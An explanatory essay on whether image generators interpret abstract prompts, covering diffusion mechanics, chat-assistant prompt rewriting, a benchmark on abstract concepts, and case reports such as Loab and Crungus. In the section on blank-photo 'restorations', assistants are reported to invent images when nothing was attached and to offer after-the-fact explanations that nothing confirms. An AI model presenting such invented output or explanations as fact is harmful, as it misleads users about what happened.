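# Whether image generators interpret abstract prompts, and why their behaviour on them is hard to explain

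## How a prompt becomes a picture, and three meanings of "interpret"

A text-to-image model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a picture meant to match it. DALL-E, which the American company OpenAI announced in January 2021, was the first to attract wide public attention. Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download and inspect, followed in August 2022. Use has since grown, and in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), an announcement of 4 November, OpenAI said its users were producing 4 billion images a week.

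Most prompts name things with a known look, such as a cat or a bridge. An abstract prompt does not specify what the picture should show, but the system still has to draw something. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six current models the Chinese words for 150 abstract ideas, with no hint of what to draw, and found that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew "freedom" as a bird in flight. A viewer may ask how the model interpreted the word and why it keeps drawing a bird. Both answers depend on how the system turns text into a picture.

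### One word through a diffusion model

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is old, but it is a good example because its parts are public and their sizes are known.

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Freedom" is common enough to be a single token, while an invented word is split into several fragments. The program then adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to 77 positions. A text encoder turns each position into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. The numbers for "freedom" therefore reflect the words that tend to surround it and the kinds of pictures that people have captioned with it.

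Separately, the program fills a 64 by 64 grid with random numbers, four at each position, for a total of 16,384. This grid of noise lies in the model's latent space, the space of compressed codes where the program forms the image before decoding it to pixels. Working there saves a great deal of computation, because the finished image, 512 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, contains 48 times as many numbers.

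A denoising network then works on the grid. To train it, the developers compressed captioned pictures into the same kind of code, added known amounts of noise, and had the network predict that noise from the noisy code, the noise level and the caption's embedding. They repeatedly adjusted the network to reduce its error. When the network generates a picture, there is no picture under the noise, but it predicts the noise as if there were. The program subtracts part of the predicted noise and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in, usually a few dozen times. The word "freedom" affects every step through cross-attention. Each position in the grid draws on the token embeddings in its own proportions, which the network recomputes at each step, so one word can affect the top of the picture differently from the middle.

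The prompt would otherwise have a rather weak effect on the image, so the program strengthens it through guidance. At each step it runs the network twice, once with the embedding of "freedom" and once with that of an empty text. The network can handle the empty text because the developers left out the caption for a tenth of the examples in part of its training. The difference between the two predictions estimates what the word contributes, and the program multiplies that difference by a factor the user can set. The user can also replace the empty text with a negative prompt, which describes what the image should move away from. If the negative prompt is "bird", every step pushes the image towards "freedom" and away from birds.

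After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into pixels. The system has no way to signal that a prompt has no corresponding picture, because any text produces embeddings and any grid of noise becomes an image. An image from a bare diffusion model is therefore not evidence that the model found a meaning in the prompt.

### Why the same word gives different pictures

A second request for "freedom" uses the same tokens, embeddings and network, but starts from new noise. In the early steps the grid is nearly all noise, and the network sets the picture's broad layout partly from chance patterns in it. A patch whose values happen to be slightly closer to those of a bright area may become sky. Later steps keep the sky and fill in what fits both it and "freedom". Different noise might have led to a crowd with flags or a figure on a mountain, since pictures of all these kinds could plausibly have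 the word in their captions.

The program generates the noise from a number called the seed. If a user keeps the seed, prompt and settings the same, and the sampling method adds no fresh noise during generation, Stable Diffusion returns the same picture. The variety users see therefore comes from differences in the noise, and need not reflect a change in how the program interprets the word.

Wang and colleagues called each model three times per word without fixing the seed, to see how much the pictures would vary. When the bird recurs across those calls, the starting noise is a poor explanation. The cause is more likely something that stayed constant between calls, such as the word, the trained network, the guidance setting or whatever else the provider runs around the model. Three pictures per word is a small sample, though, and a single picture supports no conclusion about repetition.

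### When a chat assistant stands in between

When someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT for a picture, the request may go through a language model before it reaches the image model. In its developer guide *Image generation*, OpenAI recommends calling the image model directly for a single picture from one prompt, and going through a language model for conversational, editable work. OpenAI says that in the second case the language model decides when and how to make an image and automatically revises the prompt. Developers can read the revised prompt in a field returned with the image.

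In OpenAI's own example, the user requests a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter. It also describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a warm, heartwarming style, none of which the user mentioned. Someone who saw only the request and the picture might attribute the sweetness to the image model, even though another model had written it into the prompt.

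xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, describes a similar arrangement. Its chat model decides when to call the image tool, writes the image prompt itself and picks the proportions of the picture, and it can generate an image and then edit it within one request. xAI directs developers who already have the exact prompt they want to the image model itself.

This kind of prompt rewriting matters most when the prompt is abstract. If the language model turns "freedom" into "a white dove rising over a calm sea at dawn", it has chosen the bird before the image model starts, and the image model only follows a concrete description. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) tests the visual ideas of models that produce only text, and it includes this job as one of its tasks. The model designs an image for an abstract concept by writing a core idea and a visual description. The evaluation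 checks whether the answer expresses the concept through something concrete, whether that choice fits this particular concept and not just a general mood, and whether a reader could picture the result without an explanatory label.

Some systems also plan. OpenAI introduced a "thinking" mode with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes a model that researches the prompt and plans the composition before generating the image. Images 2.6 added a developer setting called complexity, which controls how much computation the model spends on planning the composition, according to the Ukrainian news item *OpenAI оновила генератор зображень* from Finance.ua.

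Safety measures can also change the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the thinking mode to turn rule-breaking requests into harmless ones. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke its policy before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. Later checks can block an image, so users see only a selection of the images generated.

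OpenAI discloses little about its image model. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the safety checks at some length but describes the training data only in general terms, as public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither this card nor the one for Images 2.0 gives an architecture, text encoder or sampling method, so an outsider cannot confirm from these documents that OpenAI's current models follow the same steps as Stable Diffusion. Other designs exist, such as GLM-Image, one of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested. Its developer, Z.ai, calls it auto-regressive, which means that it generates codes for the picture one after another, much as a language model generates a sentence.

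### Four kinds of abstract prompt

Speakers largely agree on what an abstract idea such as "freedom" or "loyalty" means, but the idea has no appearance of its own. The system has to find objects or scenes that convey the meaning, which is easier for some ideas than others. Wang and colleagues scored pictures from 0 to 1 by how much of a word's dictionary meaning was visible in them. Across the six models, "dream" averaged 0.98 and "structure" 0.96, while "excuse" averaged 0.17 and "disagreement" 0.11. They argue that an excuse consists of something said with a certain intention, and that both are hard to show in a still picture without text.

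An underspecified request, such as "a person" or "something nice for the hallway", is plainly worded, but many different pictures would satisfy it. Nothing in the text favours one age, setting or style over another, yet the picture must have one of each. OpenAI's otter was a mild case, where the scarf was the open detail.

A picture can't be faithful to the meaning of a string such as "vellorin strask", because the string has none. The program still splits it into tokens, which are fragments that also occur in real words and names, and the tokens' embeddings carry traces of that use. The resulting picture may follow from what the string resembles, or it may be whatever the model produces when the text gives it almost no direction.

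A negation such as "a street without cars" names the thing that should be missing. The text encoder receives the token for "cars" just as it would for a street full of them, so the result depends on how well the encoder and the denoising network have learned what "without" does to the words after it. A negative prompt avoids this problem because the user enters "cars" separately and the program uses arithmetic to steer the image away from it. Asking for an opposite is harder still, because "the opposite of a lighthouse" has no agreed answer, and the system or the person judging the picture must first determine what would count as one.

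### Three meanings of "interpret"

When people say that a model interpreted a prompt, they may mean only that it systematically maps texts to fitting pictures. Anyone with access to the system can test for this by examining its outputs. Wang and colleagues scored images on their scale for visible meaning and counted 0.6 or above as adequate. 90.4% of GPT-Image-2's images passed, compared with 10.2% for the weakest model, NextStep-1.1. They also had an AI judge look at a picture and choose which of two related words it illustrated. Across the six models, the judge chose correctly 81.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For "oath" and "promise" it was right only 47.2% of the time, because the pictures for both were full of handshakes, raised hands and contracts.

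So the better models do interpret many abstract words in this sense, with gaps where two meanings are close together. The exact figures may be unreliable, because another AI model scored the images for visible meaning. On 90 images that people also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.362, while the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.622. Wang and colleagues also reached all six generators through hosted services, so the results may reflect hidden steps that providers add around the image model, as well as the model itself. A systematic mapping is also a modest achievement, since a table listing one suitable picture for every word would have it.

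The word can also mean that the system has internal states that stand for the concept and cause the picture. Outputs alone cannot establish this. Researchers have to find a pattern of activity that goes with the concept across different wordings, then intervene by changing one part of the system and checking whether the picture changes as predicted. That requires an open model. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, built a toolkit for such work because a diffusion system offers so many places to intervene: the text encoder, the denoising network at each of its steps, the guidance and the decoder. They call the internal mechanisms behind the models' sensitivity to small prompt changes "poorly understood".

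In one trial, they used about a thousand prompts, in pairs with and without spectacles, to learn a small adjustment to the internal activity of SDXL-Turbo, an open model. The adjustment was meant to put spectacles on whoever is in the picture. It worked in the early part of the network for the cartoon lion Simba but worked best in the late part for the film pirate Jack Sparrow, and it did not work well for some other prompts.

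Spectacles are easy to recognise in a picture, so the prediction is easy to check. Checking is harder with "freedom". If researchers suppress a pattern and the bird disappears, they may have found the model's state for birds rather than for freedom. To show a state for freedom, they would want the same pattern to be active for "liberty" and "released from prison". They would also want suppressing it to remove broken chains and open gates as well as the bird, but not birds in pictures of a pond.

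In everyday talk, to interpret a request is to grasp what the speaker meant. Suppose one person types "freedom" to get a picture for a talk on national independence, and another types it to get one for a card to a friend who has just left a bad job. A bare diffusion model receives only that word and the noise, so with the same seed it will give both people the same picture, and at least one of them will probably find that it doesn't suit their purpose. A chat assistant that has the conversation as context can use it to tell the two requests apart, and its revised prompt may show that it did. Philosophers dispute whether using such clues amounts to grasping a speaker's meaning.

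A system can interpret a prompt in one of these senses but not another. It may pair words with suitable pictures without having any single state for the concept, and a network could have a state for "freedom" without having access to the person asking. Readers can learn little from a claim that a generator "understood" a prompt until they know which sense is meant.

### Recurring motifs

A recurring motif is a figure, object, scene or style that keeps appearing although the prompt did not ask for it. The bird is an example, since the prompt named only freedom. If the bird appears in many pictures for "freedom" but few for other words, the word is at least part of the reason. If it also appears for "economy" and "vellorin strask", the meaning of the prompts cannot be the reason, because they have no meaning in common. When a generator returns much the same kind of picture for many unrelated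 prompts, researchers call that picture a default image.

How much repetition one finds depends on whether one compares how the pictures look or the metaphors they use. For 112 of the 150 words, the pictures Wang and colleagues got from GPT-Image-2 were in the lower half of the whole collection for variation in both look and visual metaphor. Pictures from NextStep-1.1 varied much more in look, but for 31.3% of the words the varied pictures shared much the same metaphor, which a comparison of only colours and layouts would have missed.

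Finding out why a motif recurs across many pictures is different from finding out how the system interpreted a particular prompt. The cause of the recurrence might be the captions in the training data, the guidance, or a step that rewrites the prompt. If an engineer discovered that a language model adds "with a bird in the sky" to every abstract request, that would completely explain the birds, but we still wouldn't know whether the language model had grasped what any of the users meant. A network might also have a rich internal state for freedom and still draw a bird nearly every time, simply because so many captions pair freedom with birds.

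Several models kept producing the same few images for words such as "tradition", "good fortune" and "celebration". Wang and colleagues say a plausible explanation is that these ideas already have conventional symbols, but they did not test this. Testing it would require changing how often the symbol and the word occur together in the training data, retraining the model, and counting how often the symbol still appears.

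## Reports of figures and scenes nobody asked for

Wang and colleagues set out to measure repetition, but most recurring motifs came to light when a user noticed something odd and posted it, and other people tried the same request. Such case reports describe outputs that somebody found by chance, without the planned comparisons of an experiment. How much we can learn from them depends on details such as the exact prompt, the program and its version, how many pictures the user made, and how many of those the public saw.

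### Loab

In April 2022 Steph Maj Swanson, an artist and musician in Sweden who posts as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative weights. Some generators let users add a number to a prompt to set how strongly it counts, and a negative number steers the picture away from the text. Swanson typed "Brando::-1" to get something as different as possible from the actor Marlon Brando. The program returned what looked like a logo, with a city skyline and the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS".

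Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, and typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The program instead produced an older woman with long dark hair, a desolate expression and triangular red patches on her cheeks. According to *Loab* (Waite, 2022), the prompt yielded four pictures of her against different backgrounds. One looked like an album cover, and its title became her name. According to ScienceAlert, the woman reappeared when Swanson ran the prompt again with the word "loab" added. Swanson published the story in a Twitter thread on 6 September 2022. She didn't say there how many times she ran the prompt, so readers can't tell whether it produced this face every time or only in one or two batches.

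The second prompt did not mention Brando. It negated two invented words together with "skyline" and "logo". A great many pictures are unlike a skyline logo, including a portrait of somebody indoors, so it is not very surprising that a person appeared. It is harder to explain why the same person appeared in several pictures when the text gave no reason to expect one face over another. The journalist Max Read, who wrote about the thread that week, relays a geometric argument by Matthew Skala that many different negated prompts may lead to the same few images. Skala adds that this would not explain why the image was Loab.

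Swanson then began using the pictures as prompts. Some generators accept an image as input, alone or with text, and can blend two images. She combined a picture of Loab with a friend's generated picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, and typed no text. The results were extremely gory. Smithsonian magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* notes that the first pictures of Loab were not particularly frightening. Swanson blended the gory pictures with other images, and then blended the results again. By her account, almost all the pictures made this way contained a recognisable Loab, including one as a bee and one as the video-game character Kirby. Sometimes the figure disappeared from a line of pictures and reappeared later.

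Many retellings treat Loab's first appearance and her persistence as one event, although the first prompt contained nothing about a woman and the later inputs included her picture. Read doubts that anyone should be surprised if parts of a creepy-looking woman survive when a user keeps feeding in pictures of her. Her hair and red cheeks had become part of the request, much as if Swanson had typed them. The reappearances may have the same cause. A picture in which viewers no longer recognise Loab can still have her colouring or her stare, and blending two such pictures might combine enough of these traits for viewers to recognise her again.

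This explanation doesn't cover one of Swanson's observations. In PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, she said that most celebrities become more distorted after passing through an image prompt, while Loab stays much the same over several generations. She told Waite something similar. If she is right, the program may have reproduced Loab's face unusually well, but the comparison is uneven. Viewers know a celebrity's face from elsewhere and notice small errors in it, whereas they know Loab's only from these pictures and are less likely to notice changes. Loab's face also came from a generator, while the program may never have drawn the celebrity's face well. A fairer comparison would put a dozen other invented faces from the same program through the same number of blends.

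Swanson suggested that, by a statistical accident, something about the woman lies close to gruesome imagery in what the model has learned. Testing this would also require a comparison, made by blending the tunnel picture with other unhappy faces and counting how often the results turn violent. If they turned violent about as often as with hers, the association would be with sad or damaged-looking faces in general.

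Nobody outside Swanson's circle could run such tests, because she never named the software. She declined to confirm or deny which model it was in Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?* She told PC Gamer that she wanted the name kept secret because so many of the images were gory, and The Premier Daily reports that she feared starting a fashion for making such pictures. She also said the software had since changed, so the exact technique no longer worked, though people could find ways around this. Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023), in *'Haunted' AI*, a scholarly study of the case, regard the missing name as an obstacle to any material account of how Loab arose, and think it helped people to imagine her as a ghost. Without the name, it is unclear even how the program handled a prompt that consisted only of a negative weight.

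Swanson told Vice that Loab exists in several models, but she told PC Gamer that she had not experimented with this extensively. Her thread gives one example, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of a user's picture, and she found that it recognised Loab very consistently. This supports the claim that Loab persists when her picture is the input, but it does not show that a negated prompt leads a second model to the same woman. Aya Data, a data-services company, found nothing resembling her in DALL-E Mini, a free generator of the time. Schroeder's *Loab is 'an emergent island in the latent space'* reports that another Twitter user claimed to have been around when Loab first appeared, which at most adds a witness to the original event.

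Swanson also chose which pictures to show. She said she had at least a thousand with some trace of Loab, and the thread contains a small part of these. Read noticed that many of the pictures in the thread are unsettling but don't look much like Loab. The claim that the first few show "the same woman" also rests on a viewer's judgement. Pfefferkorn and Sunde describe the first picture Swanson posted as highly androgynous, with stubble on the upper lip and jaw, and point out that the press repeated her description of the figure as female without question. People who had never heard the story might think the pictures show several different people.

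Some readers suspected a hoax. The thread opens by announcing a true horror story, and it circulated as a creepypasta, a scary story shared online as though it were true. The Premier Daily quotes Swanson as telling the news site CNET that she had embellished the creepiness but had described the process and the phenomena accurately. In The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, she said that she often edits her work by hand but had not touched up the images in the main part of this story. No evidence contradicts her, and it is quite believable that a program would return several similar faces for one odd prompt. Accepting that does not require accepting that Loab "haunts" every image she touches, which was part of the embellishment.

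### Crungus

In June 2022 the comedian and voice actor Guy Kelly typed the made-up word "crungus" into Craiyon (formerly DALL-E Mini) and kept getting a hairy, snarling monster of roughly human shape. He posted the pictures on 18 June. There is much better evidence for the first appearance of the Crungus than for that of Loab, because Craiyon was public and Kelly's prompt was a single word, with no negative weight, input picture or hidden text. Anyone with a browser could type the same word, and many people did, some with variations of their own.

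According to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Boris Dayma built Craiyon from two networks. A language model called BART generated a sequence of codes from a caption, and a second network turned the codes into a picture. Dayma trained BART on 30 million captioned images from public datasets. Unlike a diffusion model, Craiyon did not make pictures by cleaning up a grid of noise, but it still had to return a picture for an unfamiliar word.

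Many people first thought of Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, whose name sounds similar and whose masks look rather like the Crungus. But when users typed "Krampus" into Craiyon, they got different pictures. This is good evidence that the program had not simply treated "crungus" as a misspelling of "Krampus". It is weaker evidence that Krampus had no influence, because two words can share a fragment, and some of its associations, and still produce different pictures overall.

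Kelly wondered about the ending, which recalls Oderus Urungus, a heavy-metal performer with a monstrous costume, and suggested that the word might sound as if it belonged to an orc. A contributor to the forum thread *Help me understand "Crungus" and "Loab"* proposed more generally that several parts of the word have associations with monsters, and that together they make it "monster-sounding". This would explain why so many people think the picture suits the word, since they have met the same names as the people who wrote the captions. But it is easy to find a plausible explanation after seeing the picture. Testing this one would require predicting which invented words should produce monsters and then counting how often they do, as researchers have since done with other made-up words.

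Contributors to the same thread tried a few words. One ran "crungus, artstation" through Stable Diffusion and got creepy monsters, none of which looked like Craiyon's. The general idea of a monster may have carried over to a second model without the particular creature, but the prompt also named ArtStation, a website where many fantasy and game artists show their work, and that could have produced monsters without much help from "crungus". The word "chungus", from an internet joke about a fat cartoon rabbit, gave fat rabbits in many styles. "Toogiewhuffle" gave one user bottles of some product and another, using the generator Midjourney, a castle growing out of an enormous tree. So an invented word does not always produce a monster, or the same picture in different systems.

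Another possibility is that "crungus" was already in the program's training data. TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* reports that a Twitter user pointed out a hidden creature called Crungus in the 2001 video game *Carnivores Ice Age*, apparently based on a demon from the game *Doom*, and suggested that the training data included jokes about it. The *Doom* demon is a floating head with one eye, so it is a poor match for the body that Craiyon drew, but captions mentioning the creature could still have linked the word to monsters in general. The training images came from public datasets, so searching their captions could show whether the word occurs there and what the accompanying pictures look like.

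People asked whether the shared pictures had created the monster by training the program to produce more of them. This cannot explain the original pictures because, as a contributor to the forum thread explained, developers train these models occasionally, on collections gathered beforehand, and the models do not learn from each new post. Swanson remarked to Waite, however, that future systems would have pictures of Loab in their training data, and the same holds for the Crungus. If a current generator produces a hairy monster for "crungus", that may only be because the model learned from pictures Kelly's followers posted in 2022. A failure to produce the monster would also be hard to interpret, because the program has changed. The creature reportedly disappeared with Craiyon's second version, in 2023.

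### Robots in ChatGPT's pictures of itself

In January 2026, users of the social network X began asking ChatGPT to "Create an image of how I treat you." *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (Gusain, 2026) describes pictures of chatbots exhausted under heaps of paperwork, chained to computers or in revolt. Other users posted affectionate scenes. The request is underspecified in an unusual way, because "you" refers to a chatbot with no body, so the system has to supply one.

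The scenes varied, but readers noticed that ChatGPT's body hardly changed. Although nobody had asked for these details, many pictures showed it as a small robot with rounded corners, a screen for a face and round knobs, or sometimes headphones, on the sides of its head.

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so it was natural to read the pictures as personal. One user tested this by switching off memory and removing any custom instructions, and got a cosy scene of a robot with a human friend. A second user reported the same result, and a third got the same type of robot but didn't say whether memory was off. Three reports are not many, but if the robot appears when the system has no history to draw on, the history can't be what produces it.

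The scene around the robot is harder to judge. A cosy picture made without memory can be compared with the grim ones, but a user would need many pictures with memory and many without, because the scene could also change from cosy to gloomy through ordinary variation between runs. The wording mattered too, since users who phrased the question differently sometimes got much more disturbing pictures. The replies can't support one reader's conclusion that people who work with software got peaceful scenes and everyone else got hints of violence, because people chose whether to post, and a bleak picture makes a better post than a dull one.

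ChatGPT still rewrites prompts when memory is off. Its language model could have specified a friendly robot with a screen for a face, or written only "an AI assistant", in which case the image model supplied details such as the knobs. The pictures look the same either way. Developers could settle this by running the request repeatedly, checking whether the revised prompt describes the robot, and then sending the image model the same text without the description. The posts on X were mostly finished pictures, and one puzzled user could only ask whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to present itself this way.

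An older count shows that robots of some sort can appear even when no chat assistant is involved. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil soon after Stable Diffusion came out, tested four prompts on that model: "artificial intelligence", the same phrase with "in healthcare" or "in science" added, and a request for a news cover image about AI. The test generated 20 images for each prompt and excluded a few nonsensical ones. Over 90% of the remaining images for each prompt contained a humanoid figure. Adding a field made little difference. Only one of the 20 healthcare images and one of the 20 science images had anything even remotely to do with the field named.

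This is stronger evidence than a set of posts. The writers chose the prompts beforehand, said what they were counting and showed all the images, including those without a robot. They also looked at the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and found humanoids or robots in 11. If the two sources had the same share of humanoids, a gap as wide as 19 against 11 would come up by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. The writers took the gap as a hint that generators could amplify a stereotype already common in stock photographs. The comparison supports only a hint, because Shutterstock sorts its results and the first 20 are not a random sample of its pictures, let alone of those that trained Stable Diffusion.

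They also changed the wording. When the prompt was "machine learning", the robots disappeared and most of the pictures were filled with illegible characters. "Machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" have closely related meanings, and journalists often use them for the same systems, so if the pictures followed from the meaning, one would expect at least some robots to remain. The robots seem instead to come from the phrase "artificial intelligence" and the photographs that people publish with it. The researchers attribute them to stock pictures in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by training a model without those pictures.

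The count can't explain the robot of 2026 in any detail, because "humanoid" covers chrome faces and glowing blue heads as well as small machines with knobs for ears, and OpenAI's image model may work quite differently from Stable Diffusion. But ChatGPT need not have any conception of its own body to appear as a robot, since a model with no chatbot attached drew robots when prompts merely mentioned AI.

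### Photographs that were never attached

In June 2026 Kris Kashtanova posted on X about asking ChatGPT to restore a photograph without attaching one. ChatGPT had produced an image anyway. Other users repeated the request and posted their results, which were often frightening and stranger than the pictures in the earlier cases. The results shared a mood but, unlike the earlier pictures, not a face or a scene.

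Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes an attempt to repeat this with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, using either no attachment or a plain white image. When nothing was attached, ChatGPT kept replying that there was no image, even when the writer insisted there was. When given the white image, it "restored" it into odd and sometimes disgusting scenes. Gemini returned the white image unchanged, which is a sensible restoration of a blank, but it made up a series of pictures when nothing was attached. Most were fairly harmless, but one was so disturbing that the outlet did not publish it.

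Unlike a bare diffusion model, an assistant can answer in words, but each assistant here did so in only one of the two situations, and not the same one. Whether a picture appeared therefore depended on how the assistant handled the request, which people outside the companies can't see. Android Authority suspected the wording, which pressed the assistants to produce an image. ChatGPT's refusals when nothing was attached also conflict with the posts that started the episode. The provider may have changed something in between, the users may have worded the request differently, or the outcome may vary from one try to the next. A few attempts by one writer can't show which explanation is right.

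The wording of the request may explain the frightening mood. Asking for a restoration suggests an old, damaged photograph, and a system that invents one may well invent faded figures and damaged faces. The pictures therefore don't show that a model produces horrors by default. To test this, someone could also ask for any picture at all, again with nothing attached, and have people who don't know which request produced which picture rate the results for creepiness. They would have to rate every picture, because users had an obvious reason to post the frightening ones. The assistants offered explanations when the writer questioned them, but they composed these afterwards, and nothing in the exchange confirms that they describe what happened.

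### Random numbers and strings

In *When AI Refuses to Dream*, a blog post of 22 September, Gonzalez (2026) describes feeding random data to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. He used random whole numbers, random identifiers of the kind that software assigns to records, and strings of 256 random characters. He hoped that meaningless input would push the models towards something unexpected.

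It mostly had the opposite effect with Gemini. The number 763530653 became a brass house number on a weathered wooden door. Gonzalez noticed that old metal kept appearing and generated seven pictures from seven random numbers. All of them showed the digits on an old metal object: a rusty licence plate, several plates screwed to wood, an oval door plate and a key. Long strings tended to produce glowing computer screens, one with a hooded figure at the keyboard. Identifiers appeared embroidered on a sleeve or engraved on a clock, with every character correct. OpenAI's model tended to produce documents, including an annotated diagram of one identifier that explained what each part meant.

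Gonzalez already had the pattern in mind when he made the pictures for seven new numbers, so they are stronger evidence than seven pictures picked out afterwards. However, the brass plates are not a default image in the full sense, because the prompts that produced them were all nine-digit numbers, and long strings that were just as meaningless gave a different kind of scene. Gonzalez points out that photographs do show short numbers on doors and keys, and long runs of gibberish on screens. On this reading, the wood and brass were not requested but belong to a fairly reasonable setting for such a number.

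He tried to avoid this by telling Gemini to use a number purely as inspiration, not as a description, but the digits still appeared on some object. Gemini answered another such request with text instead of a picture, correctly explaining that 931360149, read as a computer's count of seconds, falls on 7 July 1999. So the system worked out properties of the number that are unrelated to how numbers look in photographs. In a picture for 186561909, the digits seem to have become the years 1865 and 1909, and the scene was an old office with a ledger, a family portrait and a calendar for September 1909. One long string produced a mountain lake at dawn with a red canoe, without a screen or any text.

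Stable Diffusion's pictures, by contrast, contained no text and had no visible connection with the input. Nine random strings gave nine unrelated photographs, among them a container ship, a group of workers in helmets, a man holding out a burger and a golden robotic bee in a snowy forest. No recurring figure like Loab appeared in this small sample, but nine pictures can't exclude a weak tendency to produce one. A motif that appeared in a fifth of all such pictures would still have a 44% chance of appearing at most once in nine.

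A random string contains few fragments that people would recognise from real words, while "crungus" sounds like a name and resembles those of several monsters. Perhaps a string needs this kind of resemblance to produce the same creature repeatedly. But Kelly and Gonzalez used different programs four years apart, so only testing both kinds of string on one model could show whether the strings cause the difference in results.

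### What a case report can establish

One genuine picture is enough to show that a system can produce something, but measuring how often it does so requires counting all the pictures, not just the striking ones. If OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week and one in a million contains a startling coincidence, users will still see 4,000 of them every week. The public will see a few of those, but not the millions of ordinary pictures made in the same hour.

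Repetition by one user helps, but a short run of similar pictures is weaker evidence than it looks. A face that turned up in only half of all pictures would appear in all four pictures of a batch about once in 16 batches. If a third of Gemini's pictures for short numbers showed something other than old metal, seven metal objects in a row would still come up about 6% of the time. Someone who tries many odd prompts, as Swanson did, has many chances to get such a run by luck, and will write about the prompt that produced it.

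Case reports are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them, because a single well-chosen comparison can count heavily against a simple explanation. Typing "Krampus" quickly ruled out the idea that Craiyon had merely corrected Kelly's spelling. No such comparison could show that the fragments of "crungus" caused the monster. Showing that would require varying the fragments while holding the model and its settings fixed, and finding that the monsters appear and disappear as predicted.

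Other people can check a report only if they have what they need to repeat it. Gonzalez published his code and all his images, so anyone can rerun his test, at least until the providers replace the models behind the names. For the Crungus, the prompt is still available and the training data is public, but the version of Craiyon that Kelly used has been superseded. For Loab, there is a prompt, "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", and a selection of pictures. But the program is unnamed and, by Swanson's account, no longer works in the same way, so researchers have nowhere to repeat the test.

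## What experts and the models themselves say

Nobody could repeat Swanson's test, but many people commented on it in September 2022, and some discussed whether anyone could know where Loab came from. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told New Scientist that results like Loab reflect the "limitations of AI image-generator models" and not a creepy property that has emerged inside them. She found such results boring and worried more about the urban legends that grow out of them. Her explanation suggests what kind of cause to expect, but "limitations" could mean poor handling of negative weights, gaps in the training pictures or a tendency to return the same few images, and each possibility would need its own test.

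Swanson told PC Gamer that she wasn't sure exactly why Loab appeared, "even if I generally understand in principle how", and called neural networks a black box. In her general account, a negative weight gathers traits equally far from the thing negated, and the program can still treat the combination as one coherent concept. That would apply to any face produced with a negative weight, so it doesn't explain why this one appeared. She guessed that several generators might share the pattern because they all use CLIP or because the training dataset has a quirk. Researchers could test both guesses on open models by replacing the text encoder or training on other pictures.

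Laurens Verhagen wrote in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that Loab showed that our current understanding of AI is limited, not that horror creatures are hiding in it. He and Aitken can both be right, because the cause of Loab could be mundane and still unknown.

No researcher seems to have claimed that the cause is strictly unknowable. A journalist in Vice came closest, writing that it is "practically impossible to know exactly what's going on here" because the models learn from billions of images and are too complex. Researchers writing in 2026 make narrower statements. Prakash and colleagues say that some mechanisms in image models are poorly understood. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which is about language models, argues that reading more of a model's answers can't settle what caused them, and that researchers have to examine the computation itself.

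### Four things "impossible to know" can mean

A diffusion model on someone's own computer performs a known sequence of calculations on known numbers. Its owner can record every intermediate result, repeat the run from the same seed, and change one thing to see what happens. The strongest claim, that no investigation could find out why a picture came out as it did, is therefore false for the picture's causes.

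That record is hard to turn into an explanation. Fifty denoising steps with guidance take a hundred passes through the network, and a complete list of the calculations would be accurate but useless to a reader. People want a short account, but an accurate one may not exist for every picture. Some philosophers also deny that models interpret prompts, in the sense of grasping what a speaker meant. If they are right, the network contains no interpretation for better instruments to find.

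"Impossible to know" can also mean impossible for outsiders, because the provider keeps the system closed. This is true of many questions about Loab and about ChatGPT's robots. Researchers face the same problem. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that they could not directly repeat an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because nobody outside the company has access to the model it used. But a company chooses to keep its system closed, and its own staff can still examine it. Outsiders can also learn something about a closed system by varying the prompt and reading any revised prompt returned with the picture.

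Verhagen's use of "current" suggests a weaker claim, that present tools are not good enough. That was reasonable in 2022 and is still partly right. Researchers can now find and alter internal states for some easily recognised things, such as the spectacles in Prakash and colleagues' trial, but even those results varied between prompts. Because tools improve, we can't tell from Vice's 2022 statement what is possible now.

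Researchers might understand a model's general behaviour and still be unable to explain one particular picture. By retraining an open model, they might show that it draws birds for "freedom" because its training captions pair the two. That would not explain why one user's picture had a bird in the top left corner. Explaining that would require the exact version of the model, the seed, the settings and any rewritten prompt. If nobody kept these, it may never be possible to explain the picture, which is probably the case for the first four pictures of Loab. Sometimes a single picture is easier to explain than the pattern, because a revised prompt may include a bird without showing why the language model so often chooses birds.

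### The claim that programs only do what they are told

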